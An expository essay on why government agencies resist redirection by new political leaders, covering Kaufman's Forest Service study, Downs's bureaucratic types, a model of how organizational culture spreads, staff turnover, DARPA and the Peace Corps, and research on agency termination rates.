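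Kaufman's fieldwork can't separate these motives, because in the 1950s they led rangers to act the same way. The Service met little criticism from Congress or the public, its own professionals drafted much of the legislation that governed it, including the Multiple-Use Sustained-Yield Act of 1960, and nobody was seriously trying to redirect it. The rangers' conformity shows how well the Service's leaders could govern it in friendly conditions, but not what the rangers would have done under a hostile chief.

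Forest policy researcher Forrest Fleischman (2017) made a related criticism in *Questioning Kaufman*, arguing that the rangers' performance came from the interplay between the Service's structure and its political context, which Kaufman had ignored. He compared Kaufman's Service with India's forest departments and with the Service of his own day. Both had structures similar to the one Kaufman described, but poorer results. Fleischman attributed the difference to politics, including how much the public agreed on an agency's goals and how much corruption there was.

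Kaufman replied that he had not ignored politics. The first part of his book dealt with political forces, among others, and he had described how Pinchot manoeuvred to place the Service in the Agriculture Department rather than the Interior Department, where loggers had more influence. This is a fair defence of the book, but it doesn't answer the comparison. If agencies with similar manuals and chains of command perform very differently, those controls aren't enough to explain why Kaufman's rangers did well, and some of the protection credited to their culture may have come from allies outside the Service.

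### How much a bureau chief could change

The idea that a captured chief could redirect the whole Service also assumes that chiefs have the time and freedom to do so. Two decades later, Kaufman examined this assumption in *The Administrative Behavior of Federal Bureau Chiefs* (1981). He pointed out that most people took the power and autonomy of bureau chiefs for granted, and that few had studied what chiefs did all day. He observed six of them over a year, "literally spending whole days looking over their shoulders". One was John McGuire, who then ran the Forest Service, and the others headed agencies as different as the Internal Revenue Service and the Food and Drug Administration. *The Chiefs Remember* (2016), the Forest History Society's collection of interviews with former Forest Service chiefs, describes the research.

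The chiefs had limited freedom to act. They spent most of their time receiving and reviewing information, often from specialists who understood the subject better than they did. One employee's problem could take up as much of a chief's day as a national policy. Kaufman also thought good chiefs had to resist meddling with things that were going reasonably well, because an overaggressive chief could disrupt routines and make everyone anxious for very little benefit.

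Political superiors had considerable power over bureau chiefs. A chief could bargain a little over the timing of a meeting, but the demands of his superiors, Congress and outside groups largely shaped his schedule. He needed patience "to show deference to people with power who do not inspire admiration". The chiefs therefore do not seem to have shut politicians out. Yet the Forest History Society also attributes to the book the advice to "watch the bureaus, not the cabinet", because the second line would do more than the people at the top to set the tone of the Reagan administration. The chiefs' deference and this advice can both make sense if a bureau chief has little power to change things and a cabinet secretary, who is further from the work, has even less.

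The chiefs Kaufman studied were busy running their agencies, so their experience is a poor guide to what a chief could do if a president appointed him to overturn an agency's work and backed him for eight years.

### Presidents and their chiefs

The history of the Forest Service's chiefs gives some idea of how often presidents tried to redirect the agency. Richard McArdle became chief in 1952 under Truman and stayed on under Eisenhower and into Kennedy's presidency. He proposed raising the timber harvest to twenty billion board feet a year by 2000, and both the outgoing Eisenhower administration and the incoming Kennedy administration adopted the plan. In this case, the agency influenced the administrations' policy rather than the reverse.

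Ronald Reagan wanted a smaller government and more timber than even McArdle's target. Max Peterson, chief from 1979 to 1987, had to cut the workforce by a quarter while his staff prepared detailed plans for more timber sales. They didn't refuse, but foresters had been selling timber for decades, and on Wilson's account an order to sell more should have met little resistance anyway.

The dispute over the northern spotted owl, which lives in old forests that loggers wanted to cut, put Forest Service chief Dale Robertson under great pressure during George H. W. Bush's presidency. Bush's chief of staff ordered him dismissed, but Robertson kept his job until the early months of the Clinton administration. Clinton's officials replaced him with Jack Ward Thomas, the scientist who had led the committee studying the owl. Thomas needed a direct presidential appointment because he was not in the Senior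 Executive Service, the corps from which agency heads normally came. His successor, the fisheries scientist Mike Dombeck, stopped commercial entry into 58 million acres of roadless forest, a policy that a presidential order later made official. Dombeck resigned when George W. Bush took office.

The four chiefs who took office between 1952 and 1979 served almost nine years on average. The next three, from 1987 to 2001, averaged less than five. Political control of the chiefs had tightened, and it also reached further down. When Thomas was chief, the White House intervened directly in decisions about particular places in the field instead of relying on the Service's chain of command to carry out its orders.

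### Environmental law and new professions

By then the most important changes had come from elsewhere. On New Year's Day 1970, President Nixon announced that he had signed the National Environmental Policy Act. The act required agencies to write environmental impact statements, involve the public and use several disciplines in planning. Edward Cliff, chief until 1972, admitted in his last year in office that the Service had been poorly prepared for the world it now faced.

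Critics then took the Service to court. In 1973 a judge ruled that clearcutting, or felling every tree in an area, violated the Service's founding statute of 1897. He told its officials to seek a change in the law if they thought the practice desirable. Three years later Congress passed the National Forest Management Act, which let the Service clearcut under certain conditions but took away much of the foresters' control over when to do so. The act rebuilt the planning process and included a section on diversity that environmental groups later used to protect the owl.

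Lawsuits exposed a gap in the controls Kaufman described. An inspector checks whether a ranger followed the Manual, but a plaintiff can ask a judge whether the Manual itself complies with the statute, and the rangers' loyalty won't help if it doesn't. Courts are not principals in the sense used here, since they don't direct an agency's work in general, but they forced the Service to follow instructions that Congress had already given. According to Apple, the Service's leaders responded by moving decisions to higher offices and standardizing procedures. This would have made the Service even easier to run from the top. It also left managers with many rules, which the USDA Forest Service's *The Process Predicament* (2002) examined under headings such as "Caught in a Bind".

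The planning law also changed who worked at the Service, which had to hire wildlife biologists, archaeologists and economists to write impact statements. The biologists often challenged its decisions, and some colleagues saw this as disloyal. Court decisions on affirmative action led the Service to hire and promote more women and minorities. The Forest History Society describes how women fought for and won the right to work in the field. In Kaufman's time, about nine in ten rangers were white male foresters. More recently, only about 40 percent have had forestry training and more than 30 percent have been women, though over 80 percent are still white.

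Christopher Leman interviewed the people who then ran Kaufman's five districts, along with many other current and retired employees, for *The Forest Ranger Revisited* (1981). Tipple and Wellman (1991) concluded in *Herbert Kaufman's Forest Ranger Thirty Years Later* that environmental laws and public involvement had opened up the relatively closed system of the 1950s. Rangers in Kaufman's day had explained the Service's decisions to the public, but their successors had to lead discussions among people who disagreed, which required skill in negotiation.

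Twight and Lyden studied rangers' attitudes in 1988, almost two decades after the planning law, and saw less change in the culture. According to Apple, they thought the Service's methods of promotion and socialization had hardly changed since Kaufman's study and still worked very well. Rangers were so committed to the Service that they showed little commitment to the groups that used the forests, and Twight and Lyden doubted that those groups' comments on the Service's plans would have much effect.

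### What gave way, and when

The two restudies can both be right. Rangers may have stayed loyal to agency policy as the policy itself changed, which is how a strong culture would transmit redirection. A staff survey by Mohai and Jakes, published in 1996, offers some support. More than 70 percent of line officers, who make policy, and more than 70 percent of other staff thought that wildlife, recreation or water should be the most important use of the national forests. Line officers had usually been in the Service longer and were more likely to hold forestry degrees, so an influx of young biologists can't easily account for their answers. However, their views might have changed along with those of other Americans, and not because of the Manual. A comparable survey from 1960 would make it easier to tell.

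The vast majority of employees in the survey also believed that the agency still considered timber the most important use. But each year Congress set precise timber sale levels through the budget, usually under the influence of members from major timber-producing states. Officials who kept selling timber were obeying Congress, so the survey result does not by itself show an old culture holding out against the agency's own staff. Environmental groups that accused the Service of stubbornness were partly complaining about its obedience to the appropriations committees.

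Practice eventually changed a great deal. Robertson came to believe that traditional forestry had "hit the wall", and before he left in 1993 he made ecosystem management, which covers the wider natural system around the trees, official policy. It remained policy after he left. Timber harvests plummeted during the 1990s as courts read the Endangered Species Act more and more strictly, according to *Does Forest Service Have Future*, a 2000 article in the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*.

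That puts the change in the Service's core work at about twenty to twenty-five years after the planning law, though the first impact statements and the first biologists arrived much sooner. The delay is too long for any one president to wait out, and it fits the idea that an old agency with a strong culture changes slowly. But culture was only one cause. Plaintiffs also needed years to win their cases, and Congress spent much of the period asking for more timber and more conservation at once. Koontz (2007), in *Federal and state public forest administration in the new millennium*, adds that the changes in the Service mirrored broad changes in federal administration, so historians should be careful about tracing them all to forestry's own disputes.

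Laws and lawsuits did most to redirect the Service, and the recruits the laws brought in helped change it from within. Presidents had their clearest effect when they chose new chiefs in the 1990s, after the courts had already made the old policy very hard to continue. Reagan pushed in the direction of the traditional culture and won the staff's cooperation, but he lost ground to the groups his policies alarmed. Their membership grew quickly, and they used the money and attention to fight the timber sales.

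Kaufman had worried about this sort of future in 1960. He ended the book with the "hazards of managerial success", by which he meant that a Service so united might have trouble adapting when its surroundings changed, but readers mostly remembered his praise. In the early 1990s the Service invited him to update his account, and he told his hosts that their methods contained the seeds of their "own ultimate undoing". David Iverson, in *Kaufman's Paradox* (2017), accuses his hosts of burying the speech. Iverson isn't a neutral witness, since he was a Service economist for 29 years and helped found a group of employees critical of its environmental record, but Kaufman himself agreed that his 1960 concern had proved justified. The rangers' unity had made them effective at carrying out one idea of forestry, but it left the Service with few people likely to notice when the public wanted another.

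## How long a culture takes to form, and what staff turnover does to it

The rangers Kaufman studied joined an agency that already had a manual, a training programme and settled habits. The first employees of a new agency have none of these. In a 1965 essay, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that this makes new organizations more likely to fail than old ones, a problem he called the "liability of newness".

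New organizations have difficulty partly because they generally involve "new roles, which have to be learned", as Stinchcombe put it in a passage that Hudson quotes in *Liability of Newness*. The staff are also mostly strangers who have to find out which colleagues they can rely on. And the organization needs support from outsiders who already deal with somebody else.

An agency's habits depend more on repetition than on years. When an engineer at a new bridge inspection agency finds a crack in the first week, she doesn't know whether she or the agency's lawyer decides to close the bridge. By the tenth bridge, the staff have probably worked out who does what. By the fiftieth, a recruit who asks why the engineer decides will hear that she always has. An agency that inspects fifty bridges a year should therefore have settled habits long before one that handles a single big case every two years.

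Most tests of Stinchcombe's idea have used businesses. Many studies found that the risk of failure falls with age, even allowing for size. Others found that the risk starts low, rises and only then declines, because a new firm can live off its initial resources until they run out. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, suspected that researchers had missed the earliest failures, because public registers leave out firms that collapse while their founders are still setting them up. They used an American survey that screened 31,845 people in 2005 to find some who were just starting a business, and tracked what those founders did month by month. Early failure was much more common than previous research had suggested. Few of the conditions at founding made much difference, but founders improved their chances if they went on to raise more money, establish routines and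 win recognition from outsiders.

A government agency can survive for years without a satisfied customer, and it can lose its budget while doing excellent work. Its early support probably lasts as long as the government that founded it, and after an election it may turn out to have had no other supporters.

Stinchcombe was also writing about failure, the most extreme kind of redirection. Short of failure, a new agency should be easy to redirect because there is little to undo. But he thought organizations keep features of the period in which they were founded. According to Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*, their initial forms often persisted despite efforts to change them. If so, a principal can change an agency most easily in its first few years, and whatever the founders or their successors settle in that time may last for decades.

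### Zealots and conservers

*Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), by the economist Anthony Downs, offers a theory of how officials behave and a well-known account of how a bureau's staff changes as the bureau ages. Downs had listed his main hypotheses in a short paper, *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964). He assumed that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time, and he sorted them by what they want. Climbers want more power, income and prestige. Conservers want to keep what they have, so they dislike change. Zealots, such as Billy Mitchell, who campaigned for military aircraft, are loyal to one narrow policy and want power partly to carry it out. Advocates are loyal to a whole organization, and statesmen are loyal to society.

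Zealots with a new idea start some new bureaus. A growing bureau offers many promotions and attracts climbers. Once growth slows, conservers come to dominate, as Kling explains in *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations*. Downs thought that an ageing bureau also becomes more efficient, collects rules and puts maintaining itself ahead of doing its job well. He also claimed that older bureaus are less likely to die. Others, including Carpenter and Lewis (2004) in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, have examined this claim.

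Downs's own definitions cast doubt on the common view that this life cycle explains why old agencies resist politicians. A conserver will delay a new policy that threatens his position, but he has good reason to comply if refusing would threaten it more. A zealot is much more likely to refuse outright or resign. So a determined minister might meet more open defiance from a young bureau than from an old one, which might obey slowly.

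Downs attributed inertia mainly to the cost of changing how a large organization behaves, which is so high that officials are rational to reject most suggestions. Orders also get distorted as they pass down, because officials at each level interpret them to suit themselves or a policy they care about. If, hypothetically, each of five levels passed on 90 percent of what a minister meant, only 59 percent would reach the bottom. Both effects depend on the bureau's size, and an old bureau can be small. Downs counted an organization as a bureau only if its most senior people knew fewer than half of its members personally, so his theory would not cover an agency of a hundred people whose director knows them all.

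Downs's types are also loose enough to fit most outcomes. Kling worked at Freddie Mac, the American mortgage company, and recalls that about ten years after he left, the company went into much riskier lending than its usual business. He blames an alliance of climbers who wanted promotion and statesmen who wanted to help people buy homes. Conservers hadn't gained enough control to stop it, even though growth had slowed and the business was settled.

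Downs was more convincing about how bureaus get people to agree. A bureau whose members share goals is cheaper to run, and he listed recruitment, indoctrination and ideology as ways to achieve this. He thought bureaus prefer to recruit people who already agree because changing an adult's deepest goals is risky and expensive. Recruitment therefore affects how long a culture takes to form. A founder who hires thirty people with the same convictions could have a cohesive agency within weeks, while one who hires thirty people at random may still not have one after ten years.

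### A model of how a culture spreads

The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson modeled several of these ideas mathematically in *Organizational dynamics* (2024). The equations below come from their 2017 draft, *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance*.

Besley and Persson's running example is IBM, which dominated the market for mainframe computers and was slow to adapt to smaller machines. Its share of the overall computer market fell from 60 percent in 1970 to 32 percent in 1980. Some managers in such a company identify with the old mission (type 0) and others with a new one (type 1). Besley and Persson define the organization's culture as μ, the share of senior managers who are type 0. If μ is close to 1 or 0, nearly all senior managers identify with the same mission.

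The organization has a leader, senior managers and junior managers. In each period, there is a probability β that the leader wants what type-0 managers want. Otherwise, she wants what type-1 managers want. She knows how many managers of each type she has, but not which managers are which type.

Each period she decides whether to delegate. Delegating makes use of senior managers' better knowledge of their own divisions, and juniors work harder when they expect to serve under a boss who is getting his way. But managers of the other type will use their freedom to do what she doesn't want, so she delegates only if enough managers share her aims. This requires μ to be at least a threshold μ_H if her aims match type 0, or no higher than a lower threshold μ_L if they match type 1. Otherwise she centralizes and makes a single decision for all divisions.

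Each junior works under a randomly chosen senior manager, who acts as his mentor. The junior looks at how well each type is doing. Besley and Persson write Δ(μ) for the advantage of being type 0, and add a random element for personal taste. The total favours type 0 with probability G(Δ(μ)), which is one half when neither type has an advantage. A junior follows a type-0 mentor with probability G and a type-1 mentor with probability 1 − G. If he doesn't follow his mentor, he picks up his values from the managers around him, and becomes type 0 with probability μ.

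At the end of the period the senior managers retire and the juniors take their places. Adding up the possibilities gives the new share of type-0 managers:

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + 2μₜ(1 − μₜ)[G(Δ(μₜ)) − ½]

The term in square brackets determines the direction of change. If being type 0 is more advantageous, G is above one half and the share grows. The term μ(1 − μ) sets the speed, which is greatest when the organization is evenly split and falls to zero as everyone comes to agree. With G at 0.6, for example, a share of 50 percent rises to 55 percent in one generation, but a share of 95 percent rises only to about 96 percent.

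Managers in the model also care how well others of their own type are doing, and ξ measures how much. If ξ is large enough, each new member makes a group more attractive to the next recruit, so Δ rises with μ. The culture then has a tipping point, μ̃, where the two types do equally well. An organization that starts above μ̃ drifts toward having only type 0 managers, and one that starts below it toward having only type 1. Both end points are steady states, and the range of starting shares that leads to each is called its basin of attraction.

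If β is close to 1 or 0, the culture ends up matching what the leader usually wants, whatever it was at the start. For values in between, two agencies with the same work, funding and leadership can end up with opposite cultures because their founders hired differently. The culture also won't necessarily be the one that serves the leader best, because recruits respond to how well managers are doing and not to the leader's results.

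The agency's age doesn't appear in the equation either, and it matters only if the culture has had time to drift toward agreement. An old agency whose managers are evenly divided is easy to tip, while a new one whose founder hired only type 0 managers starts as far as possible from the tipping point.

### When a hostile leader tips the culture

Besley and Persson don't discuss changes of government, but their model can represent one as a fall in β. Once a new party takes power, the leader seldom wants what the established staff want.

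They give a special case in which every division faces the same conditions, so the leader gains nothing from local knowledge and always centralizes. If juniors' effort is also held constant, which is a further simplification, their condition for the tipping point reduces to

μ̃ = (1 − β) + (1 − 2β)/ξ

Suppose managers care as much about their group's success as about their own, so that ξ = 1. If leaders of both kinds are equally common, β is 0.5 and the tipping point is 50 percent. If β falls to 0.4, the tipping point rises to 80 percent. An agency with 90 percent type-0 managers would then keep its culture, while one with 70 percent would gradually lose it. If β is below ⅓, the tipping point exceeds 100 percent, and the agency would gradually lose its culture however large its type-0 majority. Stronger loyalty to the group helps the old culture survive. With ξ = 2, the tipping point at β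 = 0.4 is only 70 percent, and it doesn't exceed 100 percent until β falls below ¼.

Whether the old culture survives a hostile leader also depends on when she leaves. Suppose the tipping point is normally 50 percent type-0 managers, and that while she is in charge she makes the old mission so unrewarding that G stays at 0.2. An agency that starts with 90 percent type-0 managers falls to 85 percent after one generation, then to 77, 66, 53 and 38. The old culture recovers if a neutral successor replaces her after the fourth generation, but keeps declining if the change comes after the fifth. An agency that starts at 60 percent falls to 46 percent in one generation, so its old culture would keep declining even if she left then.

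In this model, a strong culture protects an agency by outlasting the leader. Managers don't disobey orders, because a leader who distrusts them takes the decision away from them. She gets the policy she asked for, but local decisions are poor and juniors put in less effort. An observer who looked only at the agency's actions would conclude that she had redirected it at once, and might be surprised when it reverted under her successor.

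The equation also implies that if every manager is type 0, the culture never changes, however badly the leader treats them, because μ(1 − μ) is zero. Change needs at least a few dissenters for others to copy. In the model, the leader can't bring them in from outside or dismiss anyone, though these are the first things many new principals try. The model also assumes that recruits arrive without a type of their own, so it fits an agency that hires experienced scientists less well than one that trains school-leavers.

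### The arithmetic of turnover

A generation in the model could be a few years or a whole career. Besley and Persson note that if only some senior managers retired in each period, the culture would have more inertia. How fast an agency replaces its staff therefore matters, and the simple calculations below use hypothetical figures to show how much.

Suppose an agency keeps a constant staff of 100, and a share q of them leave and are replaced each year, with everyone equally likely to go. If q is 10 percent, 90 of the original 100 remain after one year, 81 after two and 73 after three, so 73 percent of the staff then have at least three years' service. In general, the share with at least T years' service is (1 − q)^T.

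| Staff who leave each year | At least 3 years' service, in a two-year-old agency | At least 3 years' service, in any agency older than that by a year or more | At least 10 years' service, in an agency at least ten years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 86% | 60% |
| 10% | 0% | 73% | 35% |
| 20% | 0% | 51% | 11% |
| 40% | 0% | 22% | Under 1% |

Nobody in a two-year-old agency can have three years' service, whatever the turnover rate. The share of staff with at least three years' service reaches its long-run level when the agency is three years old, then stops rising. A century-old agency that loses 40 percent of its staff each year has no larger a share of these staff than a three-year-old agency with the same turnover.

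Real agencies depart from these assumptions, which can change the results a lot. Growth lowers the share of experienced staff. If the agency with 10 percent turnover had doubled in size over the three years, only 36 percent of its staff would have been there that long. Uneven turnover raises the share. Suppose half the posts never change hands and the other half lose 80 percent of their occupants each year. The overall rate is still 40 percent, but just over half the staff have three years' service, against 22 percent in the table. An agency with high average turnover can therefore still have a stable core of people who remember how things used to work and can tell the newcomers.

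Turnover also affects how quickly a hostile leader can tip a culture. If only a share q of managers leave each year, each year's change is q times what it would be if they all left together. In the agency that started at 90 percent, with G again at 0.2, the old type loses its majority in ten years at 40 percent turnover but in nearly forty at 10 percent, which is longer than any leader is likely to stay.

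The culture changes much faster if the principal controls hiring. If she ensures that every recruit is type 1, the old type loses its majority in six years at 10 percent turnover and in two at 40 percent. She then hardly needs to persuade or dismiss anyone. But if turnover is high, her successor could reverse the change just as quickly.

### DARPA and the Peace Corps

On this reasoning, an agency that regularly makes its staff leave should have a weak culture. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the American military, is the obvious test case. It was founded in 1958 and has long hired its programme managers for limited terms. On a recruitment page from early 2009, it gave the length as four to six years.

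If every manager at an agency served exactly five years, a fifth of them would leave annually, and at any moment 40 percent would have at least three years' service. Yet in an official account of its success, DARPA lists both a sense of mission and limited tenure among the factors that define its culture. On that view, short terms help to produce the culture, because people who must leave soon are in a hurry to achieve something.

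DARPA's description of its own virtues isn't strong evidence. Fuchs (2019), who has studied the agency's approach, listed maintaining a culture with high turnover among its challenges. Rules may also partly explain what looks like culture. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) identify the key elements of the approach as flexible administration and programme directors' authority to design programmes and to choose and manage projects. Anyone who has five years and that much authority may behave rather like their predecessor, whatever either of them believes. Yerger notes in *A Case Study on DARPA* that admirers usually credit the agency's autonomy and small size as well as its short terms. It is therefore hard to say how much each contributes.

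Still, whatever makes new arrivals fit in, they have little time to learn it on the job. In *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, Jinendra Ranka, a programme manager from 2008 to 2013, describes his own arrival. He came from a university-run research laboratory, had very little management experience and knew little about DARPA beyond its early computer network, the ARPANET. One of the agency's offices vetted him intensively and the director interviewed him. Three weeks later he was a programme manager, working on ideas he wanted to pursue.

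His account suggests that DARPA's culture came mostly from selection. Kaufman's Forest Service also looked for men who fitted, but then it trained and transferred them for years. DARPA seems to look for people who already work the way it wants, and its 2009 recruitment page described its best managers as "freewheeling innovators". Downs thought bureaus preferred this method, and an agency can use it from its first day. It also depends heavily on who does the choosing. A director who preferred cautious managers could fill most of the posts with them in about three years, because the limit on terms would create the vacancies.

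The founders of DARPA influence it now through its rules more than through personal contact. Few people who worked there in its first years can have met its recent recruits, but a term limit or a manager's right to choose projects can last after no one remembers those years. Former staff may also help preserve the culture. They know what the job is like and work in the laboratories and companies where the agency looks for its next managers, so they can recommend suitable people and discourage others.

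None of this protected DARPA's work from its superiors. Richard Van Atta, quoted in *The DARPA Model*, writes that the agency has "morphed several times". Soon after its founding, the government moved its space programmes to NASA, and about half its staff left to join NASA or to work on military space programmes elsewhere. A few years later, a senior Pentagon official made DARPA hand over its second-largest original programme, on missile defence, to the Army, despite the dismay of some key managers. DARPA lost most of what it worked on and still became famous for how it works, so a culture based on methods may survive a change of subject that would have destroyed one based on a particular technology, such as rockets. But DARPA was young at the time, so these episodes can't show what would happen to it today.

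The Peace Corps sends American volunteers to work in poorer countries. Since the 1960s, federal law has limited most of its American staff to about five years in the agency, with some exceptions. But many of them had spent about two years doing the agency's basic work as volunteers before it hired them, so its culture may be less shallow than the table would suggest. A personnel file that starts on their first day as employees leaves out the period when they probably learned the most. If the Peace Corps has a strong culture, its former volunteers are probably a large part of the reason, and a director who stopped hiring them would damage it more than the five-year rule does.

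Short tenure is therefore weak evidence of a weak culture, because colleagues who have had little time to socialize one another inside the agency may already have had much in common when they arrived.

### Norms of the agency and norms of the profession

An agency's staff often share a profession, which makes the agency's own culture hard to judge from outside. If engineers at a bridge agency refuse to approve a repair until somebody has checked the calculations, they may have learned this at the agency, where older colleagues still tell the story of an early mistake that nearly killed people. Or they may have learned it at engineering school and would do the same at any other employer. As long as the agency keeps hiring engineers, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

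A change in hiring shows whether a norm belongs to the agency or to the kind of people it hires. Suppose an agency's engineers insist on a second check, and a new minister fills every vacancy with accountants. If 40 percent of the staff leave each year, about two thirds of the engineers will have gone after two years. If the accountants have also started to insist on a second check, they learned to do so from their colleagues, and the norm belongs to the agency. If the practice has declined as fast as the engineers have left, it belonged to them and they have taken it to their next jobs. The agency will get it back only by hiring more engineers.

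An agency norm of this kind takes time to form, since someone has to develop it and pass it on to other staff. A professional norm can be in force on the day the agency opens, because staff bring it with them. It also has supporters the minister doesn't control. Even if he rewrites the agency's manual, he can't change what the profession regards as negligence. The engineers' reputations depend on what other engineers think of them, and their licences and next jobs may too.

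Nearly all Forest Service rangers were already trained as foresters, and the agency trained them further after hiring them, so it is hard to use as evidence for the effect of either kind of training. Wilson's example of the Federal Trade Commission is more helpful, because working together there had not replaced what lawyers and economists had learned from their professions.

Professional norms can make staff willing to refuse an order, but they also make it easy to leave. An engineer with good prospects elsewhere can resign rather than spend four years arguing with a minister who ignores her calculations. Her resignation may embarrass him briefly, but it also creates a vacancy, which helps him if he wants to change the staff. The Forest Service's career rangers had fewer alternatives, since most of what they knew was useful mainly to the Service.

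Staff on short contracts don't need a promotion from the agency, so they can object with little fear of being denied one, but they can't wait for the minister to lose office. A career official with twenty years left can carry out a policy he dislikes, keep the old files and use them again after the next election. A researcher whose contract ends in eighteen months will probably have left by then, and the people she disagreed with will have hired her successor.

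## What the data say about agency age and survival

If age protects agencies, governments should close old ones less often than young ones. Closures are easier to check than staff beliefs because governments publish lists of the bodies they create and abolish. The American lists only partly support the idea. The risk of closure falls as agencies get old, but it seems to rise first, and an agency's legal basis and political enemies matter at least as much as its age.

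### The hazard rate

Researchers measure this risk with the hazard rate, the chance that a government terminates an agency in a given year if the agency has survived until then. Suppose a government founds 100 agencies on the same day and closes four in the first year, a hazard rate of 4 percent. In the second year it closes eight of the remaining 96, and the rate rises to 8.3 percent. In the twentieth year it closes one of the remaining 25. The rate is 4 percent again, so an agency runs the same risk in its twentieth year as in its first, even though fewer agencies close.

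The hazard rate for a group of agencies can fall with age even if no individual agency becomes safer as it gets older. Suppose half of 100 agencies are fragile, with a 20 percent chance of closure every year, and half are sturdy, with a 2 percent chance. The rate for the whole group is 11 percent in the first year. Ten years later, about five fragile agencies and 41 sturdy ones remain, and the rate has fallen to 4 percent because most of the fragile agencies have closed. An agency's age would then be a useful clue to its sturdiness, but not the reason it survived.

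### Rival predictions

Downs expected the hazard rate to fall with age because agencies build ties with the groups they serve, and those groups defend them. Theodore Lowi, another American political scientist, wrote that "the longer agencies survive, the more likely they are to continue to survive". These accounts, like Stinchcombe's liability of newness, imply that an agency is in most danger just after its founding.

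Theorists who study how politicians design agencies have reason to expect an agency to become easier to abolish each year. Politicians know that their opponents will eventually win an election, so they try to protect a new agency with laws and procedures. The coalition that created the agency is also strongest at the start, before its members retire or lose their seats.

Carpenter and Lewis predicted that an agency's risk of being closed would rise with age and then fall, because politicians know little at first about how a new agency will turn out. Over the next few years the bad agencies disappoint them and close, and most of those that remain have earned some trust.

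### Kaufman's count and its bias toward survivors

Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 421 agencies he examined, only 27 had ended. About 15 percent of the 1923 group had gone, or roughly 0.3 percent a year. He concluded that agencies were very durable but not immortal.

Lewis (2002) points out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that two snapshots fifty years apart miss every agency that opened and closed between them. If a government had founded 100 agencies in 1930 and 5 percent of the survivors had closed every year, about 11 would have been left in 1973. Kaufman would have counted those 11 and missed the closures of the rest. He also left out agencies that had closed before 1923 and all independent agencies, which may be less secure than those in cabinet departments.

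Kaufman's low figure is informative about agencies that had already lasted until 1923, but it is a poor guide to a new agency's chances of survival.

### Lewis's count and the effect of party turnover

To avoid this bias, Lewis followed agencies from their founding. Using the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal bodies, he identified 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. His data cover 6,550 agency-years, where an agency-year is one year in the life of one agency. By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies, or 59 percent, had ended. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 percent, but Lewis's article mistakenly gives 62 percent.

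Dividing 251 by 6,550 gives an average hazard rate of 3.8 percent a year, about twelve times the rate in Kaufman's 1923 group. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the methods used and the kinds of agency studied. Lewis also suspected that people overestimate how long older agencies lasted because they have forgotten the ones that closed, such as the Grain Futures Administration and the US Shipping Board.

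Lewis then asked whether agencies were more likely to end when their opponents held power. For each year he recorded whether the president and the House majority came from the same parties as when the agency began. He used a Cox model, which estimates how much each condition raises or lowers the hazard rate without assuming how the rate changes with age. A president from the other party raised the hazard rate by about 67 percent, so a risk of 3 percent a year would become 5 percent. The rate was also about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and it more than doubled in wartime, when presidents reorganized the government to fight.

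A new House majority by itself made little difference to an agency's risk of termination. The risk was highest for an agency created under unified control by one party and later exposed to unified control by the other. Lewis put the combined increase at 236 percent, apparently by adding the separate percentages. But effects multiply in a Cox model, and his published coefficients imply a termination rate nearly five times as high as under divided government with no change of party.

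The Bureau of Agricultural Economics made enemies through its work, and they later had a chance to act against it. Some members of Congress disliked its cotton price forecasts, and a community survey in Mississippi angered Southern conservatives. When the Eisenhower administration took office, the agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, closed the bureau and gave its functions to two other services.

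### How politicians might learn about an agency

Carpenter and Lewis based their prediction on the fact that politicians seldom hear about an agency unless something has gone wrong. In their model, a politician suffers a loss whenever her agency bungles its work or acts against her wishes. These events happen at random, but more often at some agencies than at others. The politician knows the average rate across agencies but has to learn her own agency's rate from experience.

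In effect, she keeps a running score:

S(t) = Z(t) − λt

Z(t) is the total loss the agency has caused by age t, and λ is the loss an average agency causes each year. A positive score means her agency has been worse than average. She closes it the first time the score passes a fixed threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closing the agency because she can't undo a closure, and waiting another year might show that the agency had been unlucky.

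Suppose the average agency causes one unit of loss a year and the threshold is 3.5. A new agency has scandals at the end of its second, fourth and fifth years, each causing three units of loss. Its score is 1 after the first scandal, 2 after the second and 4 after the third, so she closes it at age five. Another agency has no scandals in its first ten years, and its score falls to −10. If it had three equally bad scandals over the next five years, its score would rise only to −6.

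Age protects the second agency through its record, regardless of its culture. The new agency starts with no record, good or bad. The model therefore predicts a hazard rate that begins at zero, rises as it becomes clear which agencies are bad, and then falls back toward zero.

The model doesn't represent a change of government well, because it has one politician judging an agency she created. A successor who opposed the agency from the beginning may feel that she has nothing to learn. The politician in the model also can't restructure a disappointing agency or give it different work, only close it or put up with it.

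### Testing the shape of the curve

Carpenter and Lewis used Lewis's data but excluded agencies that were meant to be temporary. That left 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended. The hazard rate began above zero, peaked when agencies were about five years old and then declined unevenly. It rose again at 28 years, but few agencies in the data were that old, so the second peak may be due to chance.

They then allowed for other influences, including party turnover, war and whether a statute had created the agency. One of their models, the log-logistic, has a hazard rate that rises and then falls if a single parameter is below 1, and falls from the start if it is above 1. They estimated the parameter at 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05, which is strong evidence against a steady fall. They also rejected a steady rise, using a more flexible model that could represent one.

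In their third approach, they estimated the odds of termination separately for each of the first twenty years, without imposing a shape on the curve. The odds were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first. This difference was only just significant at the 10 percent level, which is weaker evidence than the log-logistic result.

The exact peak is uncertain. The article's abstract puts it at five years, but the smooth curves peak between five and twelve years, and the conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate. In the year-by-year results, the values for the second and fifth years are too close to tell which is higher.

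Carpenter and Lewis's results contradict the idea that agencies get safer every year. But a risk of termination that rises and then falls doesn't prove that politicians were learning. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that the founding coalition might weaken for a few years before the agency gained new supporters, which would produce a similar pattern.

Politicians were also less likely to close agencies when the budget deficit was large, although they often justify closures as saving money. Carpenter and Lewis attribute the pattern to the cost of closure, since the government must pay departing staff and usually fund the same programmes elsewhere.

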